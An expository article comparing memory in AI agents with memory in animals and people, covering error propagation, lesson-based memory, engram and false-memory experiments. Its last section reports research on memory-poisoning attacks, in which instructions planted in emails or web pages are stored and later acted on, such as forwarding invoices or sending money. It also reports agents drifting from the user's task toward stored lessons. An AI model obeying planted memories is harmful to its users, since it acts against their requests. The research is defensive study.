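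The lead grew because an agent's outputs become its records. A bad path in the store produces a bad path on the next similar task, which goes into the store in turn. This is error propagation. A small invented model shows how strongly it depends on copying. Suppose an agent makes a fresh mistake on 10% of tasks, and on the rest it repeats any mistake in the retrieved record with probability c. If it stores everything, the share of wrong outputs, e, settles where

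$$e = 0.1 + 0.9\,c\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9c}$$

An agent that repeats half the mistakes it retrieves ends up wrong 18% of the time, compared with 53% for an agent that repeats 90% of them. If a judge keeps every correct result and catches 70% of the mistakes before they enter the store, the second agent's error rate falls to about 14%. Selective addition therefore matters most for an agent that copies closely.

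Real judges are less helpful than this one. With the coarse judge, EHRAgent succeeded more than twice as often as when it stored everything, but AgentDriver still performed worse than it did with a fixed store of correct paths. When Xiong and colleagues added random errors to those initial paths, performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added nothing to the store.

Under the strict rule, AgentDriver started behind the version with corrected records, caught up, and slightly overtook it after about 2,000 tasks. Copying alone doesn't easily explain this, since the corrected paths were by definition at least as accurate. Perhaps the agent can reuse its own paths more easily than paths from a data set.

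This evidence shows that AgentDriver depends on the outputs in its records, but not that agents copy them whole, because a plan assembled from several bad parts will also be bad.

### Do newer models still follow their records?

Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Xiong and colleagues repeated the AgentDriver experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same trends, but did not repeat the other two experiments. The best evidence on later models comes from *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, across four existing memory systems.

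The researchers damaged the records to see whether the agent's results changed. They started with raw trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. They emptied some, shuffled the steps in others, and replaced others with trajectories from unrelated tasks. Success fell clearly on most tasks, especially when the records were empty or irrelevant. Newer, stronger models showed the same pattern as GPT-4o.

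An agent's general knowledge can make the records unnecessary. On one set of questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, an agent running on Qwen3-32B answered 62% correctly with intact records and between 63% and 65% with damaged ones. The results also can't show whether an agent that used a trajectory was copying it, because the researchers measured only success and not how closely the agent's actions resembled the trajectory.

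### Lessons in place of trajectories

If agents copy retrieved episodes too closely, one remedy is to give them less detail to copy. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn each finished task into short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. On later tasks, the agent sees these lessons but not the original trajectory. From the March invoice, the assistant might keep the advice to find out what an overcharge is for before asking for approval.

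The main test of ReasoningBank was WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. ReasoningBank beat Synapse, an earlier system that stores raw trajectories, with all three models tested. It also made better use of failures than a system that stores successful routines. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failed attempts raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%, while adding failed attempts to the routine-based system lowered its rate from 44.4% to 42.2%.

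Later comparisons disagree about whether lessons are better. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave coding agents records from other kinds of coding task, written at four levels of abstraction. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave agents records of the same kind of task they were doing, in simulated household chores, online shopping and school science.

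| Comparison | No memory | Raw trajectories | Distilled lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, six coding tests, GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 53.4% | 56.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, average of three settings and three models | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% |

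Much of the disagreement probably comes from how closely the new tasks resembled the old ones. Agents in a household simulation repeat nearly the same chores, so the exact commands that worked last time are useful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) likewise found raw trajectories competitive with several lesson-writing systems on the same household and shopping tasks. Repairs to different software projects have far less in common. In *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026), raw trajectories raised success only from 52.2% to 53.4%, less than lessons did, apparently because details such as file paths interfered. ReasoningBank's results fit this explanation less well, since its tasks came from the same few websites.

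None of these studies measured how much of an old record reappeared in the new output, so they don't directly show whether lessons reduce copying. Kim and colleagues do describe individual cases, including an agent that applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ task, where it could not work. They also found that on tasks agents failed without memory but solved with lessons, only 5.5% of the benefit came from reusing a particular algorithm. Most came from general working habits, such as inspecting the code first and testing a change before submitting it. An agent that picks up such a habit is neither copying an episode nor combining parts of several.

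### Lessons that agents ignore and lessons they obey

Agents may copy less from lessons because they attend less to them. Zhao and colleagues damaged the lessons in ReasoningBank, in some runs replacing them with strings of symbols. Success hardly changed, but it fell when they removed the lessons. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a lessons section in the prompt, whatever it contains.

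If the agent hardly uses the lessons it retrieves, wrong ones can't do much harm, which could also explain a puzzling result in Ouyang and colleagues' tests. The model that labelled attempts as successes or failures was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, yet raising its accuracy to 90% made little difference. AgentDriver, by contrast, performed much worse with a lenient judge.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, found that agents sometimes fail because they follow stored lessons. They collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-flash, had solved three times out of three without memory. They used a second model to compare the runs, and it classified 52% of the failures as cases where the agent had followed something in its memory. The memory item itself was wrong in 70 cases. In one, a stored rule stated that a household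 task was complete once an object was beside a lit lamp. The agent stopped at that point and failed, although the trajectory from which the rule was drawn contradicted it.

The 52% is a rough figure, because the second model relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the failure. Still, the lessons clearly had an effect in these experiments. With another model, GLM-5.3-flash, they raised success on new crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like world from 55.3% to 87.7%, and strings of symbols seem unlikely to produce that gain. Agents may follow lessons that are specific enough to act on. Lee and colleagues' lessons specify what to do and when, whereas Zhao and colleagues found many of the lessons they studied too vague to act on.

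Lessons can also draw an agent away from its task. Zhao and colleagues looked at website tasks that agents solved without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, the agent drifted towards a task suggested by the lesson, instead of the user's task, in 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the range was 19% to 45%. The agents may have changed goals or merely misread the request, since both would produce the same behaviour.

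To remedy this, Lee and colleagues linked each lesson to the trajectory it came from and encouraged the agent to check it. Average success rose from 87.0% with lessons alone to 90.2%. In the simulated worlds, when an agent opened an old trajectory, it changed its plan 43% of the time, usually to correct a lesson but sometimes to add a detail the lesson had left out. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to observing recombination directly.

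Wang and colleagues' agent instead stored only trajectories, wrote new lessons for each task, and discarded them after use. This was meant to prevent what they call error reproduction, in which a faulty lesson shapes what the agent does, the agent stores the resulting trajectory, and a model draws the same faulty lesson from it, even if the original lesson has been deleted. On household chores with Llama-4-Scout, the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the lessons and 26.7% when it kept them. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was smaller, at 96.0% against 92.7%.

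Before each task, the software chose whether to show the agent the retrieved trajectories unchanged or to extract actions to imitate, a higher-level plan, or warnings from failures. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it chose imitation 53% of the time for online shopping but 28% for household chores. How much an agent should copy seems to depend on the task, and software can learn some of this from results.

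### Rats that look ahead

Neuroscientists have debated a similar question about rats. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats paused at a junction in a maze. Cells that normally fire further along each arm became active while the rat stood still, and the position they represented swept down one arm and then the other. It looked as if the rat were considering its options, but each sweep could also have been a memory of a single run, because the rats had run both arms many times.

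Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster ruled this out more convincingly in 2013. Their rats searched for food in an open arena with 36 wells. Every second trip, the food was at the same "home" well. On the other trips it was at an unpredictable well, so the rats had to return home from many different starting points. Just before they set off, cells in the hippocampus fired in a sequence that traced a path from the rat's location to the home well. These sequences predicted the route the rat then took, even when it had never made that journey. In 2022, John Widloski and Foster added barriers and moved them around, and the replayed paths bent around the barriers in their new positions.

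In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues got a quite different result with rats that learned which arm of an eight-armed maze held food, visited it repeatedly, and had to search again when the experimenters moved the food. The task encouraged replay just before each choice, but the replay favoured arms that had held food in the past and arms the rat had not visited lately, rather than the arm it was about to enter. The researchers concluded that replay was helping to store memories rather than guide the next choice.

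Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats knew where they wanted to go and needed a route, whereas Gillespie and colleagues' rats had an obvious route to every arm and needed to choose an arm. Replay could be useful for finding a route but not for choosing a destination, which would fit the view that memory supplies plans for goals that come from elsewhere.

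Replay may also serve different purposes at different times. Elliott Wimmer and colleagues (2023) recorded magnetic signals from the brains of people learning about rewards in two alternating environments. Before a choice, replay of the relevant environment was stronger when planning ahead would help. After a reward, the longer people had been away from the other environment, the more they replayed it. This difference in timing doesn't fully explain the rat results, because Gillespie and colleagues found replay of the past even before a choice. In all these experiments, the researchers recorded replay without changing it, so they could not test whether the next choice depended on it.

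### Reminders of a single choice

Researchers can prompt a person to recall a particular memory and see what happens next. In 2017, Aaron Bornstein and colleagues had volunteers choose repeatedly between options whose payouts drifted over time, with a different picture shown for each choice. Later, the experimenters occasionally paused the choices to ask a memory question about one of the old pictures.

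The reminder picture made volunteers more likely to repeat the choice it belonged to on their next decision if that choice had paid well, and less likely if it had paid badly, even though that one old result was a poor guide to the current payout. In an earlier set of choices without reminders, a model in which people recall a few individual results also fitted behaviour better than one in which they keep a running average.

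This is good evidence that people use single episodes as precedents, and it resembles what happened when the invoice assistant's software put the fraud record first. But the volunteers only had to choose one option from a short list. They didn't have to assemble a plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can recombine episodes.

### Three records and one new invoice

A test that separates recombination from copying needs a task whose right solution differs from everything in the store, and a nearest record that points somewhere else. Suppose the assistant has to settle any price difference and any change of bank account before it pays. A new Halden invoice is 6% over the order and gives a new account number. The prompt contains three records:

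- An earlier Halden invoice was too high, and the assistant checked the surcharge against a rate card called Larch 12.
- A cleaning firm changed its bank account, and the assistant confirmed the new one with form Q7.
- A Halden invoice almost identical in wording to the new one matched its order, and the assistant paid it in two instalments.

An agent that recombines records will check Larch 12, confirm the account with form Q7, and then pay, while one that copies the nearest record will pay in two instalments. Larch 12 and Q7 are invented names that the model can't have learned in training, so if they appear in the plan, they must have come from the records. Instalments in the plan would indicate copying, because the new task doesn't require them.

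The experimenter can then edit one record at a time. If Larch 12 becomes Larch 40, a recombining agent's plan should change only in that place. If the Q7 record is removed, the plan should lose that step and keep the other. Rewording the third record so that it no longer resembles the new invoice should make little difference to a recombining agent, but a copying agent should follow a different record instead. The experimenter can measure copying by taking the share of runs that use instalments when the third record mentions them and subtracting the share when it doesn't. An agent could easily score high on both recombination and copying, by making both checks and then paying in two instalments for no reason.

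Each version needs many runs because agents sometimes fail tasks they usually solve. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, agents without any memory failed 9.7% of the time when they repeated such tasks. A difference of 10 percentage points between two rates near 50% could be due to chance with 100 runs of each version, but probably not with 400. The order of the records should also vary, in case the model gives more weight to whatever it reads last.

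Two further versions of the test would help explain the result. The first would replace the records with distilled lessons. The instalments should then disappear, unless whoever writes the lessons mistakes them for part of the method. This version would finally measure whether lessons reduce copying. The second would remove the third record, leaving the agent no close match to follow. If the agent makes both checks only in this version, it can recombine its memories, but a search that ranks records by similarity will usually retrieve something it can copy instead.

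## What altered or lost memories do to animals and people

If memory supplies only precedents to repeat or material for plans, changing a memory should change what an animal expects but not what it wants. If memory also helps set goals, changing a memory could change both. Experimenters have altered memories in mice and planted false ones in people, and some patients have lost almost all memory of their own past.

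The difficulty is that a new belief and a new desire can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a mouse starts visiting a corner it used to ignore. A simple formula for how strongly the corner attracts it is

$$\text{pull} = p \times v$$

where p is how likely the mouse thinks it is to find a reward there, and v is how much it wants that reward. If v is 10 and p rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the pull rises from 1 to 4. But it also rises from 1 to 4 if p stays at 0.1 and v rises to 40. In the first case the mouse has a new belief, and in the second it has a stronger desire. It might also come to want the corner for its own sake, without expecting to find anything there.

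### Fear of a safe box

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a box where nothing bad had ever happened to them. They altered the mice so that brain cells active during an experience would start making a light-sensitive protein, but only while the mice were off doxycycline, an antibiotic in their food. The mice explored this box (box A) without the drug, so the cells active there in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, made the protein. The researchers then put the drug back in the food so that no more cells would start making it. The next day, the mice received foot shocks in a different box (box B) while light from an implanted fibre reactivated the box A cells.

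When the eight mice returned to box A, they froze much more than before, a sign of fear. In an unfamiliar box C, they froze no more than usual. Six control mice without the light-sensitive protein had the same training but did not become afraid of box A. In a second experiment, 11 mice explored both A and C before the shocks, but the light reactivated only the box A cells. These mice also became afraid of A but not C. Nine other mice had the protein but received no light during the shocks, and they did not become afraid of box A.

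The false fear also affected where mice chose to go. After the researchers labelled the cells for one of two connected chambers and gave the shocks somewhere else, mice strongly preferred the unlabelled chamber, while control mice divided their time equally between the two.

The method depends on reactivating the right cells. It failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where about 30% of cells active in one box were also active in another, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. An earlier team had reactivated cells across the whole forebrain for longer, and its mice showed the new memory only when both contexts were present together. The procedure has since worked again in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*. Researchers labelled cells that were active when 17-day-old mice explored a box, then reactivated those cells while giving the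 mice shocks at 63 days old. The mice, now adults, then froze in the box they had explored in infancy.

The simplest explanation is that these mice falsely believed they would be shocked in box A. They presumably disliked shocks just as much before the experiment as after it, and a mouse that dislikes shocks and expects them in box A will avoid the box.

### Turning a bad memory into a good one

Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, went further and reversed the emotional value of a memory. An engram is the set of cells that store a memory, and valence is whether the memory attracts or repels the animal. The researchers labelled the cells that were active in male mice while some received foot shocks and others spent two hours with a female. The mice then explored a long box, where light reactivated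 the labelled cells whenever a mouse entered one end. Mice with the shock memory avoided that end, while mice with the pleasant memory spent more time there.

Two days later, the researchers reactivated the same cells during the opposite experience. Mice with the shock memory spent 12 minutes with two females, and mice with the pleasant memory received shocks. When the researchers tested them in the long box again, 16 mice preferred the end where light reactivated their former shock memory, and 17 others avoided the end where it reactivated their formerly pleasant memory. Mice that received the light without the new experience did not switch.

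The change carried over to the actual box where the mice had received shocks. Another 27 mice from the fear group froze less when they returned to it, although they had not been there since the shocks. They also spent more time sniffing, which the researchers took as a sign that the box now seemed more pleasant.

The switch did not work when the researchers labelled cells in the amygdala, which is involved in both fear and reward. Individual cells there may be committed to only one of these. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that the hippocampus encodes what something is, while areas that receive its signals determine whether it is good or bad. Sugar and female urine both attract male mice but activate different sets of hippocampal cells, and the hippocampal response to each stays stable when conditioning reverses its appeal. On this account, Redondo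 and colleagues left the memory of the place unchanged and altered what it led the mouse to expect. An engineer could do something similar to the invoice assistant by rewriting the outcome of a stored episode without changing the situation it describes.

The results from the long box fit this explanation less well. Mice spent extra time at the end where the light came on, even though there was no female there. The reactivated memory may have made them expect one. But reactivating a pleasant memory might also feel good in itself, in which case the mice were seeking the memory rather than acting on information from it. The time they spent at that end can't distinguish between these two explanations.

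### Rewards during sleep

In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation* (2015), De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues made mice seek a place by rewarding them while they slept. In each mouse, they found one place cell, a hippocampal cell that fires at a particular spot. For an hour of sleep, each time they detected the cell firing, they used an electrode to send a burst of stimulation to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that mice will work to have stimulated. This happened on average 567 times during slow-wave sleep and 11 times during REM sleep.

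On waking, the five mice spent four to five times as long in the cell's preferred spot as they had before, and they reached it sooner. In two other mice the stimulation was not rewarding, and they developed no preference for the spot. A separate group of five that received the stimulation while awake behaved much like the first five.

These groups are small. The researchers started with 40 mice and excluded most of them because they couldn't find a suitable cell. They also knew which treatment each mouse had received. All five mice in the sleep experiment changed in the same direction, but the reported p-value of 0.043 comes from an approximation. An exact two-sided version of the test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with only five animals.

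De Lavilléon and colleagues argue that the mice met criteria for goal-directed behaviour that Dickinson and Balleine proposed in 1994. They cite as evidence that the mice headed straight for the spot, that their preference for it seemed to fade over later trials without reward, and that this preference depended on the stimulation being rewarding. But they did not report an outcome devaluation test. The mice may have believed that the spot would provide a reward, or the spot may have become attractive in itself.

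The second explanation is more plausible here than in the fear experiments, because the mice had never found a reward in that spot and had no false memory of finding one. They had received bursts of pleasurable stimulation while a cell associated with the spot was firing. The stimulation may also have strengthened other associations, since any other cells active at that moment would have been paired with the same reward. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* and chose to activate the place cells directly.

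### Licking in the wrong place

Robinson and colleagues trained thirsty mice to run along a two-metre track in virtual reality. A mouse got sugar water if it waited three seconds in a reward zone near the end and licked at least three times there. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended without a reward. The researchers identified cells that fired in the reward zone and used light to activate them when the mouse was about halfway along the track.

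In 12 sessions with 8 mice, the mice licked more at the halfway point, even though licking there could make them lose the reward. On average, about 15 of the targeted cells responded, and the increase in licking tended to be larger in sessions where more cells responded. Activating a larger number of cells that did not encode any place did not increase licking.

The researchers also activated cells for the start of the track when mice were halfway along it. This did not increase licking, but the mice ran past the reward zone more often than in sessions where the researchers activated reward-zone cells, as if they thought they had further to go. A mistaken belief about where they were explains both results, while a greater desire for sugar water or a new attraction to the middle of the track wouldn't explain why they ran past the reward zone.

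The belief seems to have been temporary, because the extra licking at the halfway point did not continue once the stimulation ended. However, some hippocampal cells encode reward itself, wherever it is, and the researchers could not completely separate these reward cells from place cells. They estimate that they activated only one or two reward cells per session.

Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues trained mice to follow different rules in different contexts (*Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, 2026). Reactivating the memory of one context made the mice apply that context's rule, not just repeat a particular movement. The mice were presumably still using the rule to get the same reward, but someone who saw only their choices might easily say they had a new goal.

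### Foods people never ate

*Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories to Motivate Healthy Behavior* describes experiments in which psychologists gave adults false beliefs about childhood meals. Typically, participants filled in a questionnaire about their food history and later received a made-up analysis claiming, for example, that hard-boiled eggs had once made them ill. Not everyone accepted the suggestion, but those who did reported less interest in eating eggs. Similar suggestions worked with dill pickles, strawberry ice cream, vodka and rum. People who came to believe they had loved asparagus as children reported liking it more.

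Participants might just be complying. Someone who is told that eggs once made them ill, and then asked how much they would like some eggs, can probably guess what the experimenter expects. One way to address this is to measure how much people eat in a setting that seems unrelated. People who had accepted a suggestion that spoiled peach yogurt once made them ill ate less peach yogurt a week later, in what they thought was a separate taste test.

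In 2008, Cara Laney and colleagues gave participants misleading clues about the purpose of their study. When asked later what the real purpose was, participants generally believed the clues, which makes deliberate compliance less likely. The same year, Elke Geraerts and colleagues told 180 people that egg salad had made them ill in childhood. A significant minority came to believe it and ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches soon afterwards. They still ate fewer four months later, which a wish to please the experimenter probably wouldn't explain.

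Comparing people who accept a suggestion with people who reject it is also a problem, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who already found eggs slightly unpleasant might more readily believe that eggs had once made them ill.

If the effects are real, they are harder to explain as changed beliefs than most of the mouse results, because the food is itself the outcome, not a place where a reward might be. Rats that fell ill after eating a food stopped wanting it, and a false memory of illness might work the same way. But a person who avoids peach yogurt may still like the taste and only fear getting ill. An experimenter could ask participants to rate the taste of a yogurt they know is safe. If they rate it lower than they did before the suggestion, more than their expectations about illness must have changed.

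The asparagus result is the best evidence here that memories help to set goals, since asparagus poses no danger to fear. But people may have reasoned that if they loved asparagus once, they would probably enjoy it now. That would be a new belief about their own tastes, and it might become true when they tried it.

Food preferences can also shift without false memories of childhood events. In *Incidental exposure to hedonic and healthy food features affects food preferences one day later*, people who had briefly seen information about how enjoyable foods were had a stronger preference for tasty foods over healthy ones the next day. Information about healthiness had no reliable effect overall. Perhaps the memory brought taste to mind when people were choosing, so they gave it more weight.

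### Patience without a pictured future

People with amnesia who have lost their memories of particular events, and can't imagine their own future in detail, are ordinarily about as willing as other people to wait for a larger reward. Rösch and colleagues report this, and Kwan, Craver and colleagues, in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, and Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022) support it. The finding is evidence against the idea that people need such memories to keep caring about their future.

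Rösch and colleagues also reported that prompting these patients to imagine the future makes no difference, but the evidence is mixed. Palombo and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment by Kwan and colleagues in which patients and healthy volunteers chose between amounts such as $50 now and $100 in a month. When prompted, most of the patients became more willing to wait, as healthy people did. But *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice in Older Adults* cites another study in which prompts to imagine spending the money had no such effect. The patients who responded may have relied on general knowledge, such as that they like holidays and that holidays cost money.

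Rats seem to differ from people on this point. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* cites several studies in which rats with hippocampal damage discounted delayed rewards more steeply. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) suggest that the difference may arise because rats wait for real food, whereas people in these studies mostly answer questions about imaginary money. If so, the patients' answers may be a better measure of what they know about sensible choices than of how they would cope with waiting. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that among people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment, those with worse episodic memory discount more steeply, though Alzheimer's damages much more than the hippocampus.

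Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, more clearly makes people discount future rewards steeply. It also makes them worse at imagining the future, according to Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*. Since hippocampal patients imagine the future poorly but don't discount steeply, poor imagination alone probably doesn't make people impatient.

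A gambling task shows more directly what hippocampal patients lose. Players choose cards from several decks and have to learn which decks pay best in the long run. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that hippocampal patients developed no preference for any deck, while patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage tended to prefer the risky ones with large wins. Changes in the hippocampal patients' sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, showed that they still reacted to the results. They apparently cared about winning but couldn't learn how, as the first two views would predict.

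Memories may still play a part in forming goals. A person who becomes amnesic as an adult has already had decades to develop preferences, which may no longer depend on the experiences that produced them. The preference for more money over less is also so general that it may survive almost any memory loss. A better test would be whether amnesic patients can acquire a new ambition, such as retraining as a nurse.

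### What devaluation would add

If a mouse visits a place more often after an experimenter alters its memory, two tests would narrow down the reason. The experimenter could make the reward worthless to the mouse, then return the mouse to the place with no reward available. The experimenter could also offer the same reward somewhere else and measure how hard the mouse works for it.

| Why the mouse visits more often | After the reward becomes worthless | When the same reward is available elsewhere |
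|---|---|---|
| It has a stronger belief that the reward is there | Visits fall | Works as hard as before |
| It wants the reward more | Visits fall | Works harder than before |
| It wants to be in the place for its own sake | Visits continue | Works as hard as before |
| It visits out of habit | Visits continue | Works as hard as before |

The second test distinguishes a new belief from a stronger desire for the same reward. Devaluation alone can't do this, because both depend on the mouse still wanting the reward.

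Robinson and colleagues' experiment would be fairly easy to adapt. After training, the experimenters could give the mice sugar water in another cage, make them ill with lithium chloride, and let them taste it again so that they learn they no longer like it. The experimenters would then return the mice to the track, with no sugar water available, and activate the reward-zone cells at the halfway point. If the extra licking disappeared, the mice had been licking to get sugar water and had been wrong about where they were. If it continued, the cells might be triggering licking directly, as in a habit.

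De Lavilléon and colleagues' experiment would be harder to adapt, because brain stimulation can't be spoiled like food. Turning down the current would give the mouse a weaker reward without making it dislike the original one. The existing results are some evidence against the simplest kind of habit, repeating a fixed series of turns, because the mice started each trial from a different side of the arena and still reached the spot sooner than before. To find out whether they wanted the spot for its own sake, an experimenter could put it behind a door and see whether they would learn to press a lever to get in, with no stimulation inside.

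## What planted memories do to AI agents

An outsider can plant a memory in an AI agent by sending it text, because the memory store is mostly text and the agent writes much of it itself. Suppose the invoice assistant reads an email from a stranger falsely claiming that the finance manager wants a copy of every Halden invoice sent to an outside address. If the assistant saves this as a fact about the manager, it may start sending copies weeks later, when the email is no longer in its prompt. As with the mice, a planted memory could change what the agent believes, what it is trying to achieve, or both.

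The first studies of these attacks assumed an attacker with unusual access. In AgentPoison, from 2024, the attacker could put records straight into the agent's memory store. In MINJA, from 2025, the attacker could only talk to the agent, and led it to carry out a harmful plan and save that plan as an ordinary record. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) objects that outsiders rarely have either kind of access. They are more likely to control something the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page, and the newer studies assume only this kind of access.

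### Written, retrieved, used

A planted record affects behaviour only if the agent writes it to the store, the search returns it in a later task, and the model then acts on it. The chance of all three is

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

A high figure for one stage can therefore go with a low figure overall.

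*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways an agent comes to write a record. The agent may follow a direct request to remember something, follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, summarise its work when the prompt fills up, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The incoming text determines what the agent stores only when there is a direct request. In the other three cases, the model judges what is worth keeping. *MemForm* (2026) adds that an attacker can influence which records the agent keeps and the order in which it consolidates them, so a store might mislead even if every record in it is accurate.

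### One altered message

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through all three stages. They built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and team messaging. The agent started every task with a fresh prompt plus whatever its memory system retrieved, and stored a record when it finished. The researchers added an instruction to one thing the agent read in the first task and did not interfere after that. They then checked whether the agent did something its user had never asked for, such as sending $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel.

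The table shows the results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five open-source memory systems.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on, share of later tasks | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
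| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |

These sequences contained 709 tasks after the first. With A-MEM, the agent retrieved the planted text in 637 of them (89.84%) and acted on it in 149 of those 637 (23.39%), or 21.02% of all later tasks. This overall rate already accounts for the writing rate, because the 709 tasks include those in sequences where the agent had written nothing.

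With Graphiti, the agent retrieved the planted text in 237 tasks and acted on it in 55, or 7.76% of all tasks. Once the text was in its prompt, the agent acted on it about 23% of the time, the same rate as with A-MEM. Nearly all of the difference between the two systems therefore comes from how often each one retrieves the text.

A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original wording, and its search returns up to five notes. Graphiti also saves the session, but its search returns only the short facts it has extracted about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti's store contained the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. Mem0 tends to lose the text earlier, because a model extracts facts before anything enters the store. Letta, the successor to MemGPT, keeps a block of core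 memory that goes into every prompt. That may be why the text's effect was concentrated in a few sequences, where the agent seems to have acted on it in most later tasks. The five systems also return different amounts of text, so the comparison is between whole products and can't isolate the effect of one design choice.

The agent obeyed the planted text 21% to 25% of the time when it first read it, before any memory was involved. It obeyed about as often when it retrieved the text from memory, except with Mem0. Being in memory apparently gave these instructions no extra authority. But the researchers also tried wording adapted to each memory system. With that wording, the agent obeyed 19% of the time on first reading and 47% on retrieval with A-MEM, and 26% and 64% with Letta. The share of later tasks affected rose to 44% with A-MEM and 46% with Letta, even though A-MEM retrieved the text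 only slightly more often than before. Agents can evidently find some claims more convincing as memories than as messages. Dash and colleagues plausibly suggest that agents treat a stored entry as something they already know because they usually have no reliable way to check where it came from.

Whether an agent acts on a planted memory also depends on its model. When Yang and colleagues gave Letta the same adapted text but ran the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent retrieved the text in every later task but acted on it in only 15% of them. Graphiti was the least affected memory system with all four models they tried.

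Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same model. Hermes loads its memory into the prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to decide to search for it. Planted content entered Hermes's store in 67% of tests and OpenClaw's in 34%. Once stored, it influenced the next session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Hermes also saves content more readily, which is normally an advantage on long tasks.

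### A store full of harmless history

Most of these agents began with an empty store, so there were few other records to retrieve instead of the planted one. Yang and colleagues therefore took 31 sequences that mixed all four kinds of work and ran them twice, once with an empty store and once after the agent had saved about 48 harmless conversations totaling around 500 messages.

| Memory system | Retrieved, empty store | Retrieved, with history | Acted on, empty store | Acted on, with history |
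|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% |

A-MEM stored the planted text in about 97% of runs, with or without the history. But a search returns only a few records, and harmless ones took some of those places. When the agent using A-MEM did retrieve the text, it acted on it about 12% of the time, the same rate as without the history. With Letta, the history may also have affected what the system promoted to core memory, since the agent hardly ever saw the text again and never acted on it.

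An assistant in its first week is therefore probably easier to mislead than one that has worked for a year. A long history might give more protection than it did in these tests, where the harmless conversations were mostly about unrelated matters. If the store were full of real invoices, a new invoice would be more likely to bring those up instead of the planted memory. Even so, a low rate per task can affect many runs. With Memora, the agent acted on the planted text in only 5% of later tasks, but each sequence averaged about 21 such tasks, and the agent acted on the text at least once in 45% of runs.

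### Records that produce more records

A planted record can stay in the store and come back whenever the search finds it, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. In propagation, the agent or its memory system creates further records with the same content. With A-MEM, when the agent retrieved planted content in sequences with one kind of work, it saw only the original record 60% of the time, only later records 8% of the time, and both 32% of the time. With the adapted wording, 63% of these retrievals included later records, compared with 40% before.

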